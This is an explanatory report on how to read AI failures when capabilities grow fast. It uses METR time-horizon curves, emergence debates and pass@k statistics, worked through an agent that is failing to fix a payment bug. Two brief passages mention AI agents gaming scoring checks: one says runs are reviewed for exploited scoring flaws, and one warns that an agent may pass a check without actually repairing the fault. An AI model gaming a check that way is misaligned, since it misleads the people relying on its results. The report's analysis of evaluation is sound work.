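# Will what AI fails at today work in a few months? Fast capability growth and how to read negative results

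## The claim and the terms it uses

AI has improved so fast in the 2020s that many people who build and study it treat the best model's failure on a test as provisional, because its successor may pass in a few months. This view affects what companies build and which research ideas laboratories abandon. It also matters for safety, since a developer may argue that a model is harmless because it failed at a dangerous task.

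Suppose a software team wants an AI agent (a language model that works through a job by itself, using tools such as a code editor) to find and fix an intermittent fault in a payment system. The job would take one of the team's engineers about a day. The team runs the agent twenty times, and it succeeds once. The team can drop the idea, redesign it by splitting up the job or supplying better logs, or shelve it and repeat the twenty tries with the next model. Rahul Sengottuvelu, chief technology officer of the financial software company Ramp, describes a practice like the third option in Anthropic's interview series *Office Hours*. He talks about finding out where a new model fails so that staff can try those problems on its successor.

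The argument for waiting starts from the premise that AI capability compounds quickly, and infers that a later model will soon succeed where the current one failed. Most public debate is about the premise, which concerns an average over many tasks and several years, but the team has to decide about one fault in one payment system over perhaps six months.

People also state the inference at three different strengths, often without noticing which one they are using:

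- Later models will overturn some of today's failures.
- Later models will overturn most of them.
- A later model will overturn this one.

A single example establishes "some", and examples are easy to find. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, recalls that it wrote perhaps a tenth of his code when it launched in February 2025. By the time of Platformer's 2026 interview, *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, he had not written a line by hand for over six months. "Most" is a claim about a rate, so testing it requires listing failures before their outcomes are known, setting a deadline, and counting how many have been resolved by then. Success stories can't establish that rate, because people have little reason to report failures that persisted. A claim about "this one" requires some idea of why the agent failed nineteen times.

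### Terms

Capability means what an AI system can do when given a task under stated conditions. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date. A negative result is a test in which a model or technique failed, or did no better than what it was compared with. An overturned failure is one that later became a success on the same or a comparable test. A failure is not overturned if the next model only fixes an easier fault.

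A technique is a way of using or training a model to get a result, such as letting it reason in steps or run as an agent. The task is what the model is asked to do, here repairing the fault. A task can become easy for newer models while a technique once used for it becomes pointless. *The haunting question facing every AI product team* (Breunig, 2025) describes early companies that worked hard to tune prompts for ChatGPT's 3.5 generation, only for GPT-4-level models to handle many of the same problems with one casual prompt. A negative result about a task therefore needs a different follow-up from a negative result about a technique.

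A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time, d, is the time it takes to become twice as large, so that Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/d). Starting from one hour:

- With a doubling time of 6 months: 2 hours after 6 months, 4 after 12, 8 after 18.
- With a doubling time of 12 months: 2 hours after 12 months, 4 after 24, 8 after 36.

In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski recommends the rule of thumb that ten doublings multiply the starting value by about a thousand. Ten doublings take five years at the faster rate and ten years at the slower one.

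Hours are a natural unit here because the best-known measure of AI progress uses them. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, times skilled people on software tasks and runs AI agents on the same tasks. It then fits a success curve, which gives a model's chance of success as a function of task length or difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80% time horizon is the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) writes the success curve as p(t) and the horizon at success rate q as p⁻¹(q). A model with an eight-hour 50% horizon has even odds of completing a job that would take a person eight hours, and if it succeeds, it usually finishes much sooner.

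This report also uses two other measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single scale. It is broader than a time horizon but harder to interpret. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model, before any further training, predicts unseen text, so lower is better. OpenAI reports it as log-perplexity.

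A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first. Its growth starts to slow at the inflection point, and the curve then levels off. The standard form is σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ). At x = −4 it equals 0.0180 and the pure exponential eˣ equals 0.0183, which are too close to tell apart in noisy data. At x = 2 the sigmoid is 0.88 and the exponential is 7.4. A plateau is a period in which a measure of capability stops rising or rises far more slowly than before. Saturation can look similar on a chart, but it is a fault of the benchmark, which no longer distinguishes between models because their scores are so high.

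Elicitation is everything a tester does to get a model's best performance, including the choice of prompts, tools, reasoning time and surrounding software. METR first tries a new model on a small practice set, chooses a scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps) and fixes spurious failures. It then runs the real test six times per task and checks whether the model had a large enough budget of text to work with. A team that skips these steps may mistake a limit of its set-up for a limit of the model. In Anthropic's *Office Hours*, Cherny describes a set of problems that he gives to every new model. Claude Fable struggled with them at first, but with better elicitation, in which Cherny had it direct a group of subagents, the same model became the first to get through the whole set.

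### How the premise can hold while the inference fails

Capability may be growing exponentially in a different domain from the one the team needs. According to a METR note (2026) by one of the main researchers behind the time-horizon work, horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. That gap is five to seven doublings, so if horizons in both domains double every six or seven months, as software's did over the long run, visual computer use trails software by roughly three to four years. Someone who watched an agent fail to click through a web form could have been right about exponential growth and still have waited a long time for an agent that could do it.

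Success rates also vary widely between tasks within a domain. METR found that on tasks close to the time horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate is an average over many tasks, and the rate on any one of them may be far from 50%. The payment fault looks like a mixed case, which is mildly encouraging, because the agent succeeded once in twenty attempts. But that result is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%. The team should also read the record of the successful run, in case the agent passed the automatic check without repairing the fault.

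Other failures have little to do with capability. The logs may omit the event that triggers the fault, or the agent may lack permission to open the relevant database. Ramp's engineers work out each step of a correct run, then ask whether the agent lacked context or the right tool. If so, a stronger model might find a way around the problem, but supplying the missing context or tool is quicker than waiting for that model.

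Even a large improvement can fall short of what the job requires. Going from 5% to 50% success would be enough for a team that can easily check each repair and discard the bad ones, but not for a team that wants the agent to change a live payment system unattended. In its note, METR points out that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, and it rejects the idea that people can hand over any task shorter than a model's 50% horizon.

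### The main views

The best-developed case for discounting present failures is Erdil's (2025) essay for Epoch AI, *What AI can currently do is not the story*. It compares two ways of forecasting. One extrapolates from what AI can do now and how fast that has changed. The other estimates from first principles how hard a task should be, given the brain's use of computation, the available training data and how hard feedback is to get. Erdil objects that forecasters who extrapolate carry over the limits of the systems they know. In 2013, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could take over a task only if a programmer could specify the rules, a condition that deep learning then removed. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and could not do omitted question answering, programming and mathematics, all prominent AI abilities by 2025.

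Where AI cannot do a task at all, there is no trend to extend, so Erdil starts from the fact that human brains can do it. A brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 10²⁴ over thirty years. Developers already have that much computing power and, for most tasks, enough data, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. Erdil assumes that finding one would take somewhere between the computation the field has already used, at most about 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵, an upper limit on what evolution could have used, with each power of ten equally likely. If the field's total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those fifteen powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the reasoning, but considers the result too low because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.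 The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that each power of ten is equally likely, and there is little evidence for or against it.

The essay is less reassuring for the team with the payment fault than its title suggests. Erdil is writing about progress more than a few years ahead, and grants that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI already does with minimal competence. One success in twenty is close to that threshold, so it's hard to tell whether the payment fault is such a task. A failure can also be a fairly good guide to the next few months even if it is a poor guide to the next decade.

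Product developers make a shorter-range claim. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that 95% of startups should plan on models continuing to improve at their current pace, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman explains why OpenAI might steamroll your AI startup*. A year later Kevin Weil, then the company's chief product officer, advised developers to build for abilities that are just emerging, without adding elaborate supports to work around current weaknesses. Lenny's Newsletter's *OpenAI's CPO on how AI changes must-have skills, moats, coding, startup playbooks* calls this "model maximalism". Cherny says in Y Combinator's *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny* (2026, transcript by Versolexis) that Anthropic builds "for the model six months from now", and that scaffolding may improve performance by 10–20% until the next model wipes out the gain. An app founder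 writing for Every advises spending no time on problems that will go away by themselves, but developers can follow this advice only if they know which problems those are.

Altman, Weil and Cherny all had models to sell, which is a reason to discount their claims somewhat. They also attach conditions that others often leave out when repeating the advice. Weil, as quoted in Lenny Distilled's *Build now for the AI capabilities of tomorrow*, recommends giving "another couple months" to a product "right on the edge" of what models can do. Sengottuvelu, who builds for models three to six months away, adds that the product must work today or Ramp would have no business. Cherny told Platformer that coding is solved for the kind he does, on fairly small and simple codebases, and that models still make mistakes on the very large ones that big enterprises maintain. An old payment system could easily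 be one of those. The advice also doesn't require most failures to disappear, since a startup that backs ten barely working ideas may do very well if three of them succeed.

Other writers accept that something is growing quickly but think people read too much into it. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written in May 2026, calls Claude Code a real advance but objects that METR's graph covers only software tasks, at only 50% success. He calls the belief in endless doubling the "trillion pound baby fallacy", after a baby that doubles its weight in four months but does not keep growing at that rate. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes much further and argues that unrealistic tasks and a small, biased sample of human timings make the graph close to meaningless. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend but argue that equal multiples in task length are not equally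 hard to achieve. For AI systems, moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Marcus's point about narrowness weakens the inference that today's failures will soon be fixed far more than the premise that capabilities are growing fast. Witkin's criticism does challenge that premise, or at least one prominent measurement of it, but models have already overturned some earlier negative results, and that evidence does not depend on METR's graph.

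People who expect growth to slow dispute how long the premise will remain true. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They propose that successive technologies, first larger base models and then trained reasoning, each follow a sigmoid, and that total growth can stay exponential only with new breakthroughs. They present this as a competing hypothesis and consider continued exponential growth plausible too. Even if they are right and growth slows in 2028, a model could still repair the payment fault in 2027.

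In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) admits that he was wrong to dismiss language models as toys. He now says he would not be surprised by either expert-level performance on most cognitive work within three to five years or only ordinary improvement. He asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to commit in advance to a specific capability that models will not reach. This exercise is just as useful for optimists. A team that shelves its agent until the next model could write down how many successes in twenty would justify going ahead, and how many more models it will try before giving up.

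### What depends on the answer

The decision determines how strong a version of the inference someone needs. A company planning a product around the payment agent needs the inference to hold for "this one". If it has kept the task and a way of scoring it, another twenty runs cost little, whereas a delayed launch may cost a great deal. Research planning depends more on rates. A laboratory with fifty abandoned techniques wants to know how many are worth rerunning on a new model, and whether a weakness is likely to disappear before a year of engineering around it is finished.

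Even the weakest version of the claim, that later models or better elicitation of the same model will overturn some failures, can undermine a safety argument. Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe to release because it failed at every step of a dangerous cyberattack. One of those failures may be among the ones overturned, so the developer cannot wait for proof that most such results are temporary. A claim that "the model cannot do this" therefore has to specify the model, the date and the elicitation method, and a change in the model or the method is a reason to run the test again. Wrongly expecting a failure to last is also the more serious error, because a developer who does so may release a dangerous system, while a product team that wrongly expects a failure to disappear loses some months.

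## How steady gains turn a failure into a success

The team with the payment fault has one success in twenty runs and wants to know how later models will do. If capability grows at a steady rate, the team should be able to forecast this with a success curve, but the forecast depends heavily on which curve the task follows. Among defensible curves, the wait for a 50% success rate ranges from about five months to about two years.

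### METR's curve

In a research note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the chance that an AI agent succeeds at a task as

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ is the standard sigmoid from the previous section.

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer, and the logarithms are natural. METR fits h and β to the agent's passes and failures on about 230 tasks.

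The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β.

When t equals h, the odds are even. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), and the 50% and 80% horizons together determine β. The natural logarithm of the odds is measured in logits. Each doubling of h adds β × ln 2 logits, whatever the task's starting odds.

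Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, for example, in November 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave its horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a β of 0.585, so each doubling of h adds 0.41 logits. METR has since enlarged its task suite and corrected an error that had made its curves too shallow. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its values from METR's data file in October 2026, lists about 4.9 hours at 50% and 49 minutes at 80%. These values imply a β of about 0.77, so each doubling of h adds 0.54 logits and multiplies the odds of success by 1.7.

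If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, one doubling of its time horizon raises that to 8%, two to 13% and four to 31%. Success reaches 50% after 5.5 doublings, or about 23 months if the horizon doubles every 129 days, as in METR's current fit. With the figures first reported, success would be at 7% after one doubling and would take 7.3 doublings, or 31 months, to reach 50%. Revising the measurements therefore shortened the forecast by seven or eight months, with no change in the model itself.

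The slope is uncertain. Among the other models from early 2026 on Metavert's list, β runs from about 0.59 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.96 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would make the wait 30 and 19 months respectively. Much of that spread may be noise, since METR found that a single slope shared by all models predicted unseen tasks better than separate slopes did. The fitted slopes are probably also too shallow, because agents occasionally fail very short tasks and the fit flattens the whole curve to account for those failures. When METR altered Opus 4.6's data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, although its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

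The method fails for some kinds of work because the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of whether an AI will succeed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most models, the slope relating AI success to human time is below 0.25 logits per doubling of that time. The average slope on the original software suite is roughly 0.6.

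### Why one task can move faster than the average

On METR's current curve, Opus 4.5 has a 41% chance of completing a job that takes a person eight hours. If the team used that model, its 5% success rate means the payment fault is far harder than its length suggests. A 5% success rate on the curve corresponds to tasks of about 220 hours, and no task in METR's suite is longer than 30 hours. The fault is clearly not an average eight-hour task, so there is little reason to expect success on it to improve at the average pace.

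Suppose ten tasks each take a person eight hours, and each has its own capability threshold, below which an agent always fails and above which it always succeeds. If the thresholds are far apart, the average success rate rises gradually over several years, even though each task goes from certain failure to certain success with one model release.

Real tasks are less clear-cut, but METR's data show a similar tendency. GPT-5 either passed every run or failed every run on two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon. Nguyen and Fithian looked for the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If every task had the success rate that the curve gives for its length, and runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%.

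METR lists six public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always solve and gives the results for Opus 4.6, released about three months later. The success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one task, from 0% to 83% on another, and from 25% or 50% to at least 86% on three more. Both models scored zero on the sixth. The time horizon had grown by a factor of 2.4, which on the fitted curve would raise a 25% success rate only to about 40%. Four of the six tasks are machine-learning optimisation problems, at which Opus 4.6 is unusually good, so these results probably overstate how fast success rates rise in general. Opus 4.5 scored zero on three of the tasks, and nobody could have told from those scores which one Opus 4.6 would still fail.

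A statistical model can allow for this by giving every task its own difficulty. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) does this and gets two 80% horizons for each AI model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon was 21 minutes for a task of typical difficulty for its length and 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random. The second figure is lower because a random task may be very hard. METR's Thomas Kwa replied to the post with figures of around 110 and 5 minutes for what was probably Opus 4.5. He doubted the 5 minutes, and a statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model that gave much longer 80% horizons. But Kwa agreed that allowing for differences in difficulty and for noisy human timings would make the slopes steeper. An 80% horizon of 110 minutes and a 50% horizon of nearly five hours imply a slope of about one logit per doubling. At that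 slope, the success rate on a task rises from 5% to 50% in three doublings, or about a year.

### Long jobs and small errors

Success on a single task may also change quickly because a long job is a chain of steps. Suppose that repairing the payment fault takes 100 steps, that an error at any of them ruins the job, and that each step succeeds with the same probability r, independently of the others. The whole job then succeeds with probability r¹⁰⁰:

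- At 97% reliability per step, it succeeds 5% of the time.
- At 99%, 37% of the time.
- At 99.9%, 90% of the time.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the longest chain that a model completes with probability s as ln(s)/ln(r) steps, where r is the probability of getting each step right. For a 50% chance of completing the chain, that is 3 steps at 80% reliability, 23 at 97%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Once errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of job a model can finish. Improvements at around 80% reliability hardly show in long jobs. Someone who scored only individual steps would see accuracy rise by just three percentage points between 97% and 99.9%, and might conclude that progress had stalled.

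The same idea works with time in place of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning a fixed chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Doubling the horizon takes the square root of that chance, so a task at 5% rises to 22% after one doubling and 47% after two. Reaching 99% takes much longer, because the 99% horizon is only about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon. A task that has just reached 50% needs about six more doublings to get there.

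On this model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The ratio was a quarter for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ord considered close enough, but it is a sixth for Opus 4.5. Ord changed position in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after another analyst fitted a more flexible curve in which the hazard could rise or fall. The hazard fell for every model, which suggests that the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour. Ord added that this curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the task length a model can complete 99% of the time differ twentyfold.

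An average over unequal tasks can create the same impression, as Ord had already pointed out in 2025. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks and 25% on ten-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that gave 72% at one hour would give only 4% at ten. The hazard within each task never changes, but it appears to fall because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier group.

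Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's cannot show whether the hazard within a task is constant, and showed how repeated runs can help. Under a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If succeeding twice is instead as likely as succeeding once at a 1.4-hour task, for example, then extra length reduces the chance of success more than it would under a constant hazard, and each task's own curve is steeper. Zhao found no clear evidence of a declining hazard for any model in METR's data. For the frontier models in the newer data set, the median estimate was close to the 1.4 in this example.

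This result depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, including that difficulty relative to length has the same distribution among short and long tasks. When Zhao kept only tasks whose human times came from actual attempts, none of the ten frontier models in the newer data set still differed clearly from a constant hazard. A steep curve also doesn't prove that agents get worse as they work, because long tasks may be harder for them per minute.

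The table applies each of these curves to a task with a 5% success rate. It assumes that the horizon keeps doubling every 129 days and that the task becomes easier at the same rate as the rest of the suite. The last row also assumes that Zhao's model, which describes one AI model at a time, holds from one generation to the next.

| Curve that the task follows | Doublings from 5% to 50% | Time |
|---|---|---|
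| METR's average curve, current slope for Opus 4.5 | 5.5 | 23 months |
| Declining hazard, as in Ord's 2026 post | 3.5 | 15 months |
| Task of typical difficulty, from Moss's model | 3.0 | 13 months |
| Constant hazard, as in Ord's 2025 paper | 2.1 | 9 months |
| Zhao's median estimate for frontier models | 1.1 | 5 months |

The top row describes a population of tasks, and the unanimous runs are good evidence that most single tasks change faster than the population does. The bottom row needs the most assumptions. For a task whose true success rate is 5%, about a year is a reasonable central guess. But if the curve is steep, so that each task goes quickly from never succeeding to always succeeding, most tasks that an agent cannot yet do have a success rate of zero and may stay there for years.

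Sinha and colleagues also tested whether errors are independent. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Accuracy on each individual turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, and the more they planted, the more new mistakes the models made. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not. Without such reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn. Its reasoning counterpart R1 completed over 100, and GPT-5 over 2,100. A change in technique can therefore remove a cause of failure within one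 generation of models, and none of the curves in the table accounts for this.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers argued about abrupt gains before anyone measured time horizons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that in 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", such as multi-step reasoning, at which smaller models do no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do well. Many readers concluded that nobody could predict what the next model would be able to do.

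Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be a product of the scoring. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the test gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 0.1%. At 80% per digit it scores 11%, at 95% it scores 60%, and at 99% it scores 90%. Accuracy per digit can improve gradually while the test score stays near zero and then rises sharply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general rule that a smooth rise in a hidden score can look like a sudden jump if a test reports only whether the score has passed a threshold.

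Someone who needs the right total gets nothing from nine correct digits if another digit is wrong, so for that person the ability does arrive suddenly. But a tester who had recorded the number of correct digits could have anticipated it.

Newer experiments show that scoring cannot explain every jump. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small language models of five sizes, with ten training runs at each size that differed only in their random starting point. They tracked the probability a model gave to the correct next word or symbol, a smooth measure of the kind Schaeffer's group recommended. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, this probability stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The jump came at different times in different runs, and it never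 came in some runs of the smallest models.

The researchers traced these jumps to attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier text. When they took the model from just before a jump and gave 16 of its heads the attention patterns from just after it, most of the new ability appeared at once. These are single examples in models far smaller than any commercial one. An average over thousands of such examples could still rise smoothly, as METR's curve does over tasks that go from failure to success one at a time. So Schaeffer's group can be right about many benchmark charts even if some abilities form abruptly inside the model.

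### Telling a near miss from a distant failure

The easiest check is to run the task more times. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. At a true rate of 5%, twenty attempts would all fail about 36% of the time. Zero successes in twenty is compatible with any true rate up to about 14%. It takes roughly 300 straight failures to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Under a constant hazard, a task at 1% needs 2.7 doublings to reach 50% and one at 0.1% needs 3.3, a difference of two or three months. On METR's average curve, the difference is over a year and a half.

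Researchers have tried to reduce the number of runs they need by extrapolating. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tries to predict success over as many as 1,000 attempts from between one and a hundred attempts per problem, and checks the predictions against results from 10,000 attempts. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that two sets of problems can give identical results over n runs per problem and still differ in how many an agent would solve with more runs, however many problems each set contains. Any forecast beyond n runs therefore depends on an assumed distribution of difficulty. A team that cares about one task is better off using its budget for more runs of that task.

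Partial credit records information that a pass/fail score omits. For the payment fault, the team could record whether each run reproduced the fault, found the responsible code, wrote a repair and passed the tests. If eighteen of the nineteen failed runs found the right code and then broke something else, the agent is close to succeeding. If they all stopped at the logs, the one success may have been luck. The fault is intermittent, so perhaps it happened to occur during that run, and a better model would also need it to occur.

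Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the task, is a third probe. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes work from 2024 in which researchers fine-tuned smaller models to shift the point at which an ability emerges, and fitted a law to the shift. If a few dozen worked examples lift a model from 0% to 40%, it probably already had most of what the task requires. Extensive training can teach the task outright, so a gain from it is little evidence of how a successor will perform without those examples. The same paper cites evidence that abilities track pretraining loss more closely than model size, and often appear once the loss falls below some threshold. A developer that can forecast its own loss can therefore roughly estimate when an ability will appear.

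It is still unclear how far such methods will go. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models became abruptly better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step, and that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) gives the most careful forecasts of timing so far. Howe trained 30 tiny models with identical settings and different random starts, and tried to predict when each would learn to continue a repeated pattern. Before a model learns this, it forms an attention head that looks at the previous symbol. The time at which this head formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models acquired the ability, with a median warning of about 15% of the training run. Howe then fixed the prediction rule and tested it on two new set-ups, where the forecast interval contained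 the actual time in 19 of 20 runs.

Two of Howe's results count against simpler warning signs. Partial credit may show that something is under way, but the models' gradual improvement at the task before the jump gave no information about when the jump would come. The internal sign alone could also mislead. Howe built an artificial language in which looking at the previous symbol was useful in itself, and trained ten models that could never acquire the target ability. The rule raised a false alarm on all ten. Requiring both the internal sign and some early success at the task removed every false alarm and still gave advance warning.

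That method requires access to the model's internals during training and knowledge of which component comes first, and nobody knows this for a skill as broad as debugging a payment system. The team can still combine two kinds of evidence from its own runs, by looking for occasional full successes and for failures that get further with each new model.

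## Benchmark trend lines and how well they are measured

The waiting times in the previous section assumed that time horizons double every 129 days, the slope of a line METR draws through its measurements of successive models. At that rate, the wait for a task of typical difficulty was about 13 months. With METR's longer-run doubling time, it would be 19 months. If progress has recently become almost twice as fast, as METR concluded after an investigation at Anthropic in autumn 2026, the wait could be about seven months.

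### How METR draws its line

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR starts from a set of tasks, now 228, that take people from a second to 30 hours. Most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear success criterion that a program can check.

METR measures how long each task takes a person by timing hired professionals, who have about five years' experience on average. They usually get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks had too few valid timings, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

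METR times people who have never seen the code before, so it compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, and thinks that someone familiar with the project would need less time. The team's figure of one day for the payment fault is for an engineer who knows the system. An outsider might need several days, so the fault belongs further up METR's scale than eight hours, which may explain part of why the agent does so badly on it.

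AI agents then attempt every task several times. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR fits the success curve described in the previous section to each model's passes and failures. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that twenty variants of one problem don't dominate the result. To calculate the 95% interval, it repeatedly draws random samples of families, tasks and runs and refits the curve each time.

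After estimating the horizons, METR plots the logarithm of each one against the model's release date and fits a straight line through the models that were the best available when they came out. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the method does not build in the exponential pattern, because release dates play no part in estimating the horizons. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic growth on the data up to March 2025, and both fitted much worse.

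### How much the slope depends on the tasks

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was wrong or agents could easily cheat on them. It then remeasured 14 models. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These changes made the trend line since 2023 steeper.

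| Line starts in | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

The top row barely changed, partly because METR could not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and kept their old values. METR thinks the difficulty of the new tasks is distributed slightly differently, since it has no strict rule for choosing tasks. Changing the tasks alone shortened the doubling time on the trend line since 2023 by five weeks. METR's 95% interval for the new doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which accounts for uncertainty from the sample of tasks but not from the choice of starting year.

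The starting year matters more. A forecaster who starts in 2024 expects nearly five times as much growth over the next year as one who starts in 2019. The later start picks up a recent change sooner, but it relies on fewer models, so one lucky result near the end can change the slope. Starting in 2023 is a reasonable compromise for the payment team. METR's later corrections have changed the doubling time for that start only slightly, to 129 days.

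METR also switched the software it uses to run the agents. On the same tasks, the horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes with the old software to 78 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Much of these differences is due to chance, although o3 and GPT-4o did score significantly higher with the old software, which probably elicited slightly better performance from them. METR attributes only a small share of the January changes to the switch.

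### Where the task set runs out

The table gives METR's January values for five models, followed by its later values for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. A correction in March lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the January values for the newest models are slightly too high.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
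|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

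The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 13 times the lower end, a difference of nearly four doublings. At the rate METR has measured since 2023, that is 16 months of progress. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

METR estimates a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and needs both shorter and longer tasks to do so. Its suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people have completed timed runs of only five of them. Once a model passes many of the longest tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a few results and on the shape of curve METR assumes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, suggests that the apparent acceleration at Opus 4.6 may therefore be a statistical artefact, because the model happened to solve some of the hardest tasks.

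METR's own checks show that its highest horizon estimates can depend heavily on which tasks are included. Leaving out its public tasks cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from the machine-learning optimisation problems mentioned in the previous section. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by only 5–10%.

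The human timings are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. When task lengths are noisy, the longest ones are usually overestimates, so the best models probably look better than they are. METR's rough correction would lower their 50% horizons by about 30%, but anything from no reduction to 60% is plausible. Capping all tasks at eight hours lowers recent horizons by 10–15%.

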